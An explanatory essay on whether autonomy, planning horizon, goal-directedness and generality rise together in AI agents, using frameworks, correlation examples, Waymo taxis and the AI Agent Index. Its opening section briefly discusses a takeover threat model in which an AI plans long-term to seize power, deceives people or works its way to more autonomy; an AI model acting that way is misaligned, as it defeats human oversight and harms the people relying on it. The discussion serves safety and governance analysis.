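# Do autonomy, planning horizon, goal-directedness and generality rise together in AI systems?

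## The dimensions, and four meanings of "independent"

An AI agent is a system that perceives an environment, such as a city street, a web browser or a Go board, and acts in it to reach a goal. Agents differ in how much they do without a person's approval, how steadily they pursue a goal, how far ahead they plan and how many kinds of work they can handle. Many researchers treat these as separate dimensions and give a system a level on each. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls this set of levels an agentic profile.

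Whether the dimensions can move separately matters for safety. Dung (2025) argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that an AI would probably need long plans to take power from humanity, and that people could stop helping a system that relied on them to start it or to carry out its actions. If so, holding one dimension low might keep an otherwise powerful system safe. Dung adds that this protection is incomplete, since a system without autonomy might still do great harm by deceiving people, or might eventually find ways to become more autonomous. If the dimensions rise together whatever designers do, holding one low is impossible.

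### What each dimension measures

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous because the passenger names a destination and the car chooses the lanes, the speed and when to brake. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, points out that a car about to crash has no time to consult a human controller, and that its autonomy leaves people with less control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale of autonomy from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scale has six levels, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight.

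Goal-directedness is how consistently a system's behaviour serves one objective, including when conditions change. A household thermostat is about the simplest case. If someone opens a window in January, the heating runs until the room is back at 20 degrees. A pocket calculator has no state that it seeks out or maintains, so Dung does not count it as goal-directed. In a more demanding sense, a system under goal-directed control represents outcomes, works out which action leads to which outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value. A system under habitual control repeats the actions it has learned tend to lead to reward in a given situation. Psychologists tell the two apart in animals by spoiling a reward after training. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will, if it acts from habit, keep pressing for a while after it stops wanting the food.

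A system's planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or time, it takes consequences into account when choosing what to do. A chess program that gives up a bishop to win the queen six moves later is looking at least six moves ahead. A thermostat is persistent, but it responds only to the current temperature. In place of planning horizon, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use goal complexity, which is how many subgoals a system can break an objective into, order and balance. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), published in Nature, uses the same dimensions. Horizon and complexity often go together, but a forester who plants oaks for timber has a simple goal a century away, while an ambulance dispatcher balances many goals within a few minutes. The length of a task also doesn't determine how far ahead a system plans, because a job that takes a person eight hours may consist of a hundred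 short steps, each of which depends only on the one before.

Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which a system works well. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can translate letters, explain tax rules and write code, so it is more general than a program that only plays chess.

Authors list different dimensions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), for example, uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes an OpenAI definition that stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, and an Anthropic one that stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools.

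Two further properties are easy to confuse with these. One is efficacy, which is how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Their scale combines the system's power within its environment with the kind of environment, so a robot with slight control over physical objects gets the same level as a system with substantial influence that works only through people. A trading program that runs unwatched all night on simulated money has high autonomy but low efficacy, and the reverse is true of a crane that an operator controls with a joystick.

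Published definitions of autonomy and efficacy overlap, which is a source of the confusion between them. Dung grades efficacy by whether a human is in the control loop, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by how far the designers let an agent operate without its user's involvement. Adding an approval button therefore lowers both efficacy on Dung's account and autonomy on theirs. If a study combines these two definitions and finds that autonomy and efficacy rise together, the result is partly due to the definitions.

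Capability is how well a system performs when it tries a task, however much freedom it has. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares an AI agent to an employee who is able to do a job alone but must still ask before doing it. Capability also differs from generality. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into capability and generality, and defines generality as comprehensive performance up to a given level of difficulty. Suppose two programs each solve 50 tasks out of 100. Program A solves the 50 easiest, whatever their subject, while Program B solves some very hard chess problems but fails at easy sums. A is more general, because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty.

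### The product and the model inside it

Most current agents contain a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and the finished product can differ widely in generality. For example, an airline's customer-service agent may handle only bookings and refunds, even though the model inside it could also write a sonnet or debug a spreadsheet.

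The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* similarly distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. In the Act's definition, as quoted by the European Commission, such a model "displays significant generality" and can go into many different downstream systems. According to the Commission, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system in its own right.

Because of this distinction, two surveys of the same agents could reach different conclusions about whether autonomous agents are general, if one recorded the range of each product and the other the range of its model. The distinction also affects how easily a limit can be removed. A chess engine cannot write a letter whatever its owner tells it, but the airline's agent might become a much broader assistant if it were given new instructions and a few extra tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of a single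 underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold.

### Four questions about independence

People who call two dimensions independent may be making any of four claims. The conceptual claim is that one can define each without referring to the other. The statistical claim is that they are uncorrelated across existing systems. The causal claim is that a designer can raise one while holding the other fixed, and the economic claim is that such a design would survive competition.

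Height and weight show that we can infer little about independence in one sense from independence in another. They are different concepts, measured with different tools, but they correlate, since taller adults tend to weigh more. It is still possible to change weight alone, because an adult can gain ten kilos without growing taller. Whether the two are independent economically depends on the market as well as on the body. A very tall, very light man can exist and can train hard, but a rugby club looking for a second-row forward wants height and bulk together and will not hire him, while a high-jump coach might.

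Conceptual independence is the easiest kind to establish for AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments whose scenarios vary an AI's autonomy while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. These scenarios are coherent, which is all that conceptual independence requires. But engineers may not be able to build every system that researchers can describe.

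Feng and colleagues address the causal question by fixing the model, its tools, the computer the agent works on and the request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They vary only the user's role, through five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. When the user is a consultant, the same agent draws up a research plan, carries it out and comes back for feedback. The example makes a good case that autonomy is a design decision, but planning changes with it. An operator does the long-term planning, while a consultant leaves most of it to the agent, which then has to plan further ahead even though the model is the same. A designer can therefore change several aspects of a system's behaviour without changing its capabilities.

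Lowering autonomy is also easier than raising it. Zheng and colleagues grade capability on five levels and set a maximum level of autonomy for each, so a system able only to advise should not run a workflow. Their scheme still lets designers give a system less autonomy than its capability permits. Feng and colleagues point out that designers can give a weaker agent more autonomy by confining it to simple, well-defined tasks. This restriction makes the agent less general.

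The taxi also illustrates the economic question. Engineers could build a car that waited for its passenger to specify every action, but *Agency in Humans and AI* argues that it could never serve the general public efficiently as a taxi, and it is hard to imagine a company making money from one.

### Correlation, common causes and time

The usual measure for the statistical question is the correlation coefficient, *r*. For a group of systems with levels *x* and *y* on two dimensions, it is

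*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means a sum over all the systems. A system that lies above average on both dimensions, or below average on both, adds a positive amount to the top line. A system that is high on one and low on the other subtracts. The result runs from −1, when the points fall exactly on a descending line, to 1, when they fall exactly on a rising one. A value of 0 means that there is no straight-line relation.

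Take five people who are 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 centimetres tall and weigh 60, 55, 70, 65 and 80 kilos. The top line comes to 250 and the bottom to about 304, so *r* is 0.82. Its square, 0.68, is the share of the variation in weight that a straight line based on height accounts for. This is a strong correlation, and still the person of 165 centimetres weighs less than the person of 160. A single narrow, highly autonomous machine is therefore enough to refute the claim that autonomy and generality *always* go together, and is no obstacle to a high correlation between them. (Levels of autonomy or generality are rankings, with no guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Statisticians often apply the formula to ranks in such cases, which here gives 0.80.)

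A correlation does not show what causes it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, so giving a child larger shoes would not improve their reading. In AI, the obvious candidate for a common cause is capability, since better training may both lengthen the plans a model can follow and widen the range of its tasks. Factor analysis, a method of finding a few shared dimensions behind many test scores, is one way to look for such a cause. If capability were the whole explanation, planning horizon and generality would rise together from one model to the next, but a company could still restrict its product to a single domain without shortening the product's plans.

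Two variables can also be uncorrelated when one affects the other. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes, so gas use and indoor temperature show almost no correlation even though the gas heats the house. Similarly, if companies gave their most capable agents the least freedom, for fear of expensive mistakes, their records could show no link between capability and autonomy even if capability made autonomy possible.

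It also matters whether the figures compare systems at one date or follow them over time. For example, a driverless taxi might score 4 on autonomy and 1 on generality, while a chatbot scores 1 on autonomy and 4 on generality. Five years later, the taxi might score 5 and 2, and the chatbot 2 and 5. The more autonomous system is the less general one at both dates, yet both systems have become more autonomous and more general over the five years. The fear that AI systems will end up high on all four dimensions is a prediction about change, so a comparison of today's systems cannot refute it. But a shared upward trend is only weak evidence that the dimensions are linked, because many unrelated things increase over the same five years.

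### Where the debate starts

Dung describes a system's agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Generality is not one of them. On this account, one system is more of an agent overall than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so two systems often can't be ranked.

In Dung's scheme, a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to score on any other dimension. A robot that moved at random might, strictly speaking, act without help and affect the world, but Dung holds that its behaviour would have no systematic purpose and that real independence requires goals of one's own. The condition is weak, since even bacteria meet it, and it gives no reason to expect a highly autonomous system to be *highly* goal-directed. Dung argues that the other four dimensions are conceptually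 independent, so a system could be high on any selection of them and low on the rest. Dung also expects the capacity for long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence, in both animals and AI systems. Conceptually independent properties can correlate, as height and weight do, but only evidence can support this expectation.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, "especially in combination":

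- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness;
- long-term planning.

Someone using a search engine for a literature review has to type queries, choose papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic. Chan and colleagues consider factory robots autonomous but say they lack agency, because the robots work only within the factory and affect only the product in front of them.

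The phrase "especially in combination" concerns what makes a system agentic, not whether the four characteristics will arrive together. Chan and colleagues give other arguments for their forecast that systems will become increasingly agentic. One is that a system that needs less human intervention can do a task more cheaply. Another is that agency may emerge from general improvements in capability, even if no designer sets out to add it. They cite the finding that asking a language model to think step by step greatly improves its sequential reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. If general improvements have a strong effect on agency, a developer who wants only a more capable model may also get a longer planning horizon.

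Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, takes a position between these. Bent's dimensions are environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to keep track of a situation over time. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which compares 21 scholarly works, Bent coined the last term, though other authors discuss memory under different names. Temporal coherence differs from planning horizon because a system may remember everything that has happened without planning past its next step.

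Bent holds that researchers can evaluate each dimension independently but that the dimensions interact. Temporal coherence supports richer models of the environment. Learning depends on temporal coherence, because a system has to retain its history to learn from it, and allows the system to form and pursue more complex goals. Autonomy is "closely tied" to the ability to understand and manipulate the environment. For most of these pairs, Bent describes an influence in each direction, but the two influences differ in kind. A better grasp of its surroundings may enable a machine to work alone. The claim that more autonomy "drives the development" of better environmental interaction, however, is about engineers, who may or may not choose to improve a machine's senses so that they can leave it unattended.

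Bent doesn't measure how strong the interactions are, and one of the paper's illustrations suggests that they can be loose. On a scale of threshold, intermediate and advanced, Bent rates a robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate for autonomy but only at the threshold for environmental interaction, although these two dimensions are supposed to be closely tied. The vacuum is also rated intermediate for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history, though it cannot improve with experience. These ratings are qualitative and describe a typical product. Autonomy can exceed environmental interaction here because cleaning a living-room floor requires so little understanding that a machine with a few sensors can do it alone.

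## Systems that are high on one dimension and low on another

A robot vacuum is a modest example of a system whose levels differ across dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four better-known systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Three of these scales are described below.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the user dictates | No goal | Performs no task |
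| 1 | Automates a single task | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks, with the user ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, with the user's input on critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call for different abilities |
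| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Creates goals of its own without limit | Every human cognitive task |

A system's efficacy level depends on how strongly it can influence its environment (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and on the type of environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). Constrained influence in a simulation is level 1. Each step towards stronger influence or a more consequential environment adds a level, so comprehensive control of a physical environment is level 5. A system that can only observe is level 0.

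The scales overlap somewhat. A system goes from level 1 to level 2 on autonomy by automating a range of tasks instead of one, which is close to becoming more general. The overlap is greater in other schemes. Lassiter and Bent note that the levels of autonomy in a scheme by Morris and colleagues correlate with its levels of generality. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete at a set success rate, so a machine that does one simple job unattended for ten years has little autonomy under this definition.

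### Four rated systems

The four systems rated in the 2025 preprint are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as a browser; and Waymo's driverless taxi.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
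| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves, while people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 because a person has to begin each task and check the output.

Autonomy and generality are negatively correlated (*r* = −0.43). Average autonomy is 3 and average generality is 2.25. AlphaGo and Claude are average on autonomy, so they add nothing to the numerator of the correlation formula. ChatGPT-3.5 adds −1 × 0.75 and Waymo adds 1 × −0.25, for a total of −1. The denominator is √(2 × 2.75), or about 2.35. The same calculation gives correlations of 0.94 for efficacy with goal complexity, 0.64 for goal complexity with generality, 0.63 for autonomy with efficacy, 0.43 for autonomy with goal complexity, and 0.40 for efficacy with generality.

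Four systems are far too few to establish a trend. Every value of the correlation *r* between −1 and 1 is equally likely when two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are measured on four random systems. A correlation at least as far from zero as −0.43 would occur more than half the time, and one at least as far from zero as 0.94 about 6% of the time. The table has six pairs of dimensions, which gives six chances of finding a correlation that extreme.

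Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also picked the systems to illustrate their method, and adding one more could reverse the sign of the correlation between autonomy and generality. A spelling checker, for example, might score 1 on both, and adding it to the table would change the correlation from −0.43 to 0.22.

The ratings are matters of judgement. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it cannot change the rules of Go or affect anything outside the game, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with complete mastery of the game. A rater who gave that mastery more weight could call AlphaGo's influence comprehensive and give it 3. Efficacy would then match autonomy in all four systems, for a correlation of 1, and the correlation between efficacy and goal complexity would drop from 0.94 to 0.43.

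AlphaGo also shows that goal complexity can be a poor substitute for planning horizon. It rates only 2 for goal complexity because everything it does serves the single goal of winning, yet an early move may pay off two hundred moves later. Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, so AlphaGo uses one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position, while a search explores how the game might continue. If its 2 were replaced with a 4 for planning horizon and the other systems' ratings stayed the same, the correlation with generality would change from 0.64 to −0.52.

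### One component, several dimensions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but the two have the same level of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute such jumps to the components that developers add to a model. Reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering, may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because the system can get around some obstacles without human guidance. Memory raises goal complexity by letting the system continue a sequence of actions over time. Access to outside information can also raise goal complexity, because the system no longer depends only on what it learned in training.

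Suppose someone wants the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday. A chat model without tools can explain how to search for one. If a developer connects it to a browser, the model's output can open a web page, and the page's contents become the model's next input. The system can now buy a ticket, so it has more efficacy. It can go through ten pages while its user is away, so it has more autonomy. When the direct train is full, it can look for two connecting trains and compare the total price, so it can handle a more complex goal. All three gains come from the same loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

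Comparing the two models is not a clean test of this explanation, because they come from different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more capable as well as better equipped. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute its higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning. Rating a single model with and without its tools would be more informative. The equal ratings for generality may also hide some progress, because level 3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of human cognitive work.

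Adding tools can raise three dimensions at once, but the developer can still hold autonomy down. For example, the developer of the ticket-buying system could make it wait for approval before every click. This would reduce its autonomy and take up more of the user's time, but the system could still work out that two connecting trains might be cheaper than one.

### Narrow systems that run unattended

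Waymo's taxi is the most autonomous of the four systems, but it does only one job. By September 2026, the public could ride in Waymo's taxis in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Driving is easier to automate because the output is always a path for the car to follow. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), detailed maps show the software the roads in advance, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A separate program checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision.

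The car also gets feedback quickly. If it drifts towards the kerb, its sensors detect the error in time for the software to correct it. Waymo can also have the software practise the whole driving task in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator in which the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions. It also describes an automated critic that flags poor driving on real roads so that engineers can train the software on better alternatives.

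In an uncertain situation, the software can stop the car and send a question to a person. According to a February 2026 letter from Waymo, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, remote staff give advice only when the car's software requests it, and the software can reject the advice. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, too few to watch each car continuously. They would also be too slow for emergencies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 to staff abroad, and people then need a few seconds to look at the scene and reply. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second.

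Some critics doubt that this counts as full autonomy. Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims, and criticizes all seven companies it asked for refusing to disclose how often staff intervene. Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026) has since reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides and roughly once every 200 miles. Incorrect remote advice can also have serious consequences. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect advice. The taxi still fits level 4, which allows for human oversight in difficult circumstances, but not level 5.

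Stopping as a fallback can also cause problems, because it may keep one car's passenger safe, but many stopped cars can block a fire engine. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals, but they also sent a surge of requests for confirmation. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* quotes the company as saying that slow responses to these requests contributed to congestion. The city reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

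In November 2026, Waymo kept its cars autonomous by limiting where they drove, which illustrates a trade-off between autonomy and scope. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways and that Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. The cars continued to drive themselves on surface streets, making more than half a million trips a week.

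High-frequency trading programs have an even smaller set of actions, since they can only place, change or cancel orders. A market-making program offers to buy a share at, say, $10.00 and to sell it at $10.01, and earns the difference when both orders succeed. The exchange confirms a trade in a fraction of a millisecond, and the program can recalculate its profit or loss just as fast. Nobody could approve orders at that speed, so the firm sets limits beforehand on order size, how many shares the program may hold and how much it may lose. If the program reaches a limit, it can cancel its open orders. The firm then usually misses some profit, although it may also be left with shares whose price is falling.

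A fallback for a fast automated system has to work within seconds. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program was narrow, its actions were simple and it had rapid feedback on every trade, but nobody stopped it in time to prevent the loss.

An implanted defibrillator operates without an easy fallback. A wire in or near the heart picks up each beat, and the device measures the time between beats. When the beats stay too fast for too long, based on thresholds programmed by a cardiologist, the device classifies the rhythm. It may try a short burst of rapid pacing, or charge and deliver a shock. It then checks the rhythm again and repeats the treatment if necessary.

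A patient whose heart has stopped pumping loses consciousness within seconds, so a defibrillator cannot wait for a doctor to approve a shock. It may give a painful shock by mistake. Cardiologists accept this risk because the device has few rhythms to tell apart, engineers can test it on recordings of real hearts, and patients often die without treatment.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the defibrillator would probably score 4 for autonomy, 1 for generality and about 1 for goal complexity. It plans only a few seconds ahead. It therefore shows that a system can be highly autonomous without being general or planning far ahead.

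### A general system that waits for its user

A chat model without tools has broad scope and little autonomy. Its scope is broad because it was trained on text about almost everything, and because contracts, recipes and computer programs can all go through the same text box. Its autonomy is low because the software stops after each answer. The user picks the task, supplies missing facts, judges the answer and acts on it.

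This division of labour lets a company release a model that is unreliable on many of the subjects it covers. A user who gets a bad answer can often just ask again. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a car has no refresh button and its makers have to deal with the consequences of an error. But chat users can guard only against errors they recognise. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar area of tax law may act on a wrong answer as readily as on a right one.

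A more capable model used through the same text box would still stop after each answer. It might do more before stopping, such as drafting an entire business plan instead of one page, so its autonomy could rise a little. To raise its autonomy much further, the developer would have to let the system continue without a new message or give it some way to act.

People make up for what each of these systems lacks. Waymo's engineers do much of this work before the journey, by mapping streets, simulating accidents and deciding where the cars may go, while a chatbot's user does it during the conversation. Engineers cannot prepare in the same detail for every question a chatbot might receive, which is one reason a general system is harder to leave unattended.

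### How much the exceptions prove

The taxi, the trading program, the defibrillator and the chat model show that autonomy and generality need not rise together, but how much such systems weaken the overall correlation depends on how common they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 systems, 96 are spread evenly over levels 1 to 4, each with the same level on both dimensions, and the other four have level 4 for autonomy and level 1 for generality. The correlation is still 0.87. With 20 such exceptions it falls to 0.47, and with 50 it falls to 0.05.

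Which systems researchers count therefore matters a great deal. A survey of all automated machines would include many defibrillator models and trading programs, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) requires at least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale and excludes single-domain agents, so it could not include any of the narrow systems described here.

These exceptions also follow a pattern that random noise would not produce. Their narrowness helps make their autonomy practical, because engineers can anticipate more of what will happen. Feng and colleagues describe this trade-off between generality and autonomy for weaker agents, and it can ease as technology improves. Waymo's cars have spread to more cities without putting drivers back behind the wheel, though in all 14 cities they still perform only the task of driving.

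### General models inside narrow products

Some narrow autonomous systems now contain parts of general ones. To handle rare scenes, Waymo used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to train a component that interprets camera images, and then refined it on driving data. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, and software that looks only for free space might drive through. The component can recognise the danger and signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

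Waymo found that general models are too slow for real-time control and too poor at spatial reasoning, so they provide hints while faster components drive. Waymo's largest models are too big to run on the car's own computer, so engineers use them to train smaller models that can run there and keep much of the larger models' driving skill.

A self-driving taxi would stay at 2 for generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because passengers cannot use it for unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. Its training is much broader than that rating suggests. Even so, the taxi would be harder to turn into a general assistant than an airline's chatbot, because its software produces paths for a car, whereas the chatbot's produces language.

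Waymo is only one company, and it has unusually easy access to Gemini because Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google. But its reason for using a general model would apply to other machines that work among the public. The more open the environment, the more an autonomous machine gains from general knowledge, even if it does only one job. A defibrillator deals with a limited number of heart rhythms, so it doesn't need general knowledge. A market-making program needs an answer in microseconds, and a large language model is too slow for that. A taxi will sooner or later meet a police officer's hand signals, a flooded underpass or a new arrangement of traffic cones, and nobody can list all such events beforehand.

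## What catalogues of deployed agents show

Taxis and defibrillators show that some uneven profiles are possible, but finding out how common they are requires a long list of systems, chosen by fixed rules and rated on the same scales. The closest thing to such a list is the AI Agent Index, a public database built by researchers at MIT, Cambridge, Harvard, Stanford and other universities. Its two editions differ in their rules for including systems and in what they record.

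*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each, such as its developer, its tools and any safety tests. Casper, Bailey and colleagues looked for systems that combined Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency to a significant degree. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues used chatbots with web search to find 95 candidates, kept 30 of them, and filled in 45 fields for each.

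The 2025 team worked from public documents, websites and demos, and did not run experiments on the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The ratings therefore reflect how makers present their products' design more than how the products perform.

### Levels defined by the user's role

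The 2025 edition rates autonomy on the scale of Feng and colleagues, which has one level for each role that a user can play.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and split the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
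| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot steer it |

Suppose the agent has finished researching generative AI and is about to write a report. At level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a short document with bullet points and asks the user only to approve or reject that format. At level 5, it writes the report without asking.

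Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels to help companies judge the risks of their own agents. It traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment.

The scale measures who does the planning as well as how involved the user is, because planning passes from the user to the agent as the levels rise. The Index also records "autonomy level and planning depth" in a single field. Its ratings therefore cannot show whether autonomy and planning horizon rise together. A defibrillator would be hard to place on the scale, since its patient has no say in each shock but the device plans only seconds ahead.

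Level 5 also requires less than "full autonomy" suggests. Lassiter and Bent cite the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, whereas the Index puts several products at level 5. These claims can both be right, because a research tool reaches level 5 if its user cannot intervene while it works, even if the user chose the question and will decide what to do with the answer.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that would measure autonomy by how much help an agent needs to succeed. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and then more active help, until the agent succeeds. A weak browser agent that never stops for its user would fail the first round, so the test would give it a lower level than the Index does. Autonomy measured this way would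 rise with capability partly because the levels depend on success. The Index's ratings avoid this problem because they depend on what a product lets its user do.

### Autonomy by type of product

Staufer and colleagues sorted the 30 agents into three categories: 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own work. They found that chat assistants usually operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents are at levels 1 to 2 during design and levels 3 to 5 once they are running.

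The differences follow from how people use each type. A chat assistant answers, then waits for the next message. A browser agent may have to go through many pages to book a table or fill in a form, and asking about every click would make it much less useful. Several of these products therefore ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. With an enterprise agent, people exercise much of their control before it starts work, when an employee chooses its tools and limits. A new email or a change in a database can then start the agent when nobody is watching.

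Individual ratings are less orderly than these ranges. The ratings below come from the database and from the version of the *2025 AI Agent Index* that Staufer and colleagues prepared for a June 2026 conference.

| Product | Category | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat | 1–2 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Chat | 2–4 |
| Claude Code | Chat | 1–4 |
| Perplexity | Chat | 2 in ordinary use, 5 for Deep Research |
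| ChatGPT Atlas | Browser | 2–4 |
| Comet | Browser | 4–5 |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Enterprise | 1 in design, 3 when running |
| ServiceNow AI Agents | Enterprise | 1 in design, 4 when running |
| HubSpot Breeze | Enterprise | 1–3 in design, 5 when running |

ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code can reach level 4 and Perplexity's Deep Research runs at level 5, all above the usual range for chat products. The Atlas browser can work at levels 2 to 4, and levels 2 and 3 are below the usual range for browser agents. The category boundaries are uncertain. The database lists Browser Use under enterprise platforms, but the paper counts it as one of two browser agents that give users no way to be involved during a task. With only five browser agents on the list, moving one product could noticeably change that category's range.

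Some of the ratings are also tentative. The AI Agent Index lists the *Comet* browser as either level 4 or 5 because the annotators never saw it ask for approval, though longer use might have settled the rating.

The widest ranges of autonomy occur within single products. A user of the same chat application can ask a quick question at level 1, then start a "deep research" task that runs at levels 3 to 5. This makes it hard to give a product one number. Claude Code ties with ChatGPT Agent at level 4 if researchers use each product's highest level, and with ordinary ChatGPT at level 1 if they use the lowest. The Index records how much freedom a product allows, not how much users actually grant. Anthropic has published usage data on the latter.

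### Few models, many levels of autonomy

The 30 products differ far more in autonomy than in the models they use. Most depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues write that nearly all of them do, which is a little overstated. They also report that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the products come from companies incorporated in China.

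OpenAI's own products provide a close comparison. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry and the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry list the same four models, GPT-4o and three versions from the GPT-5 series, but the products are at levels 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. The difference lies in what surrounds the model. ChatGPT returns text and images to its user. ChatGPT Agent has a browser and a terminal on a computer that OpenAI hosts, and it can sometimes carry on if the user does not answer its questions. It still needs the user for some steps, such as paying for a basket of shopping. (The entries list the models on offer, not the one that handles each task, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.)

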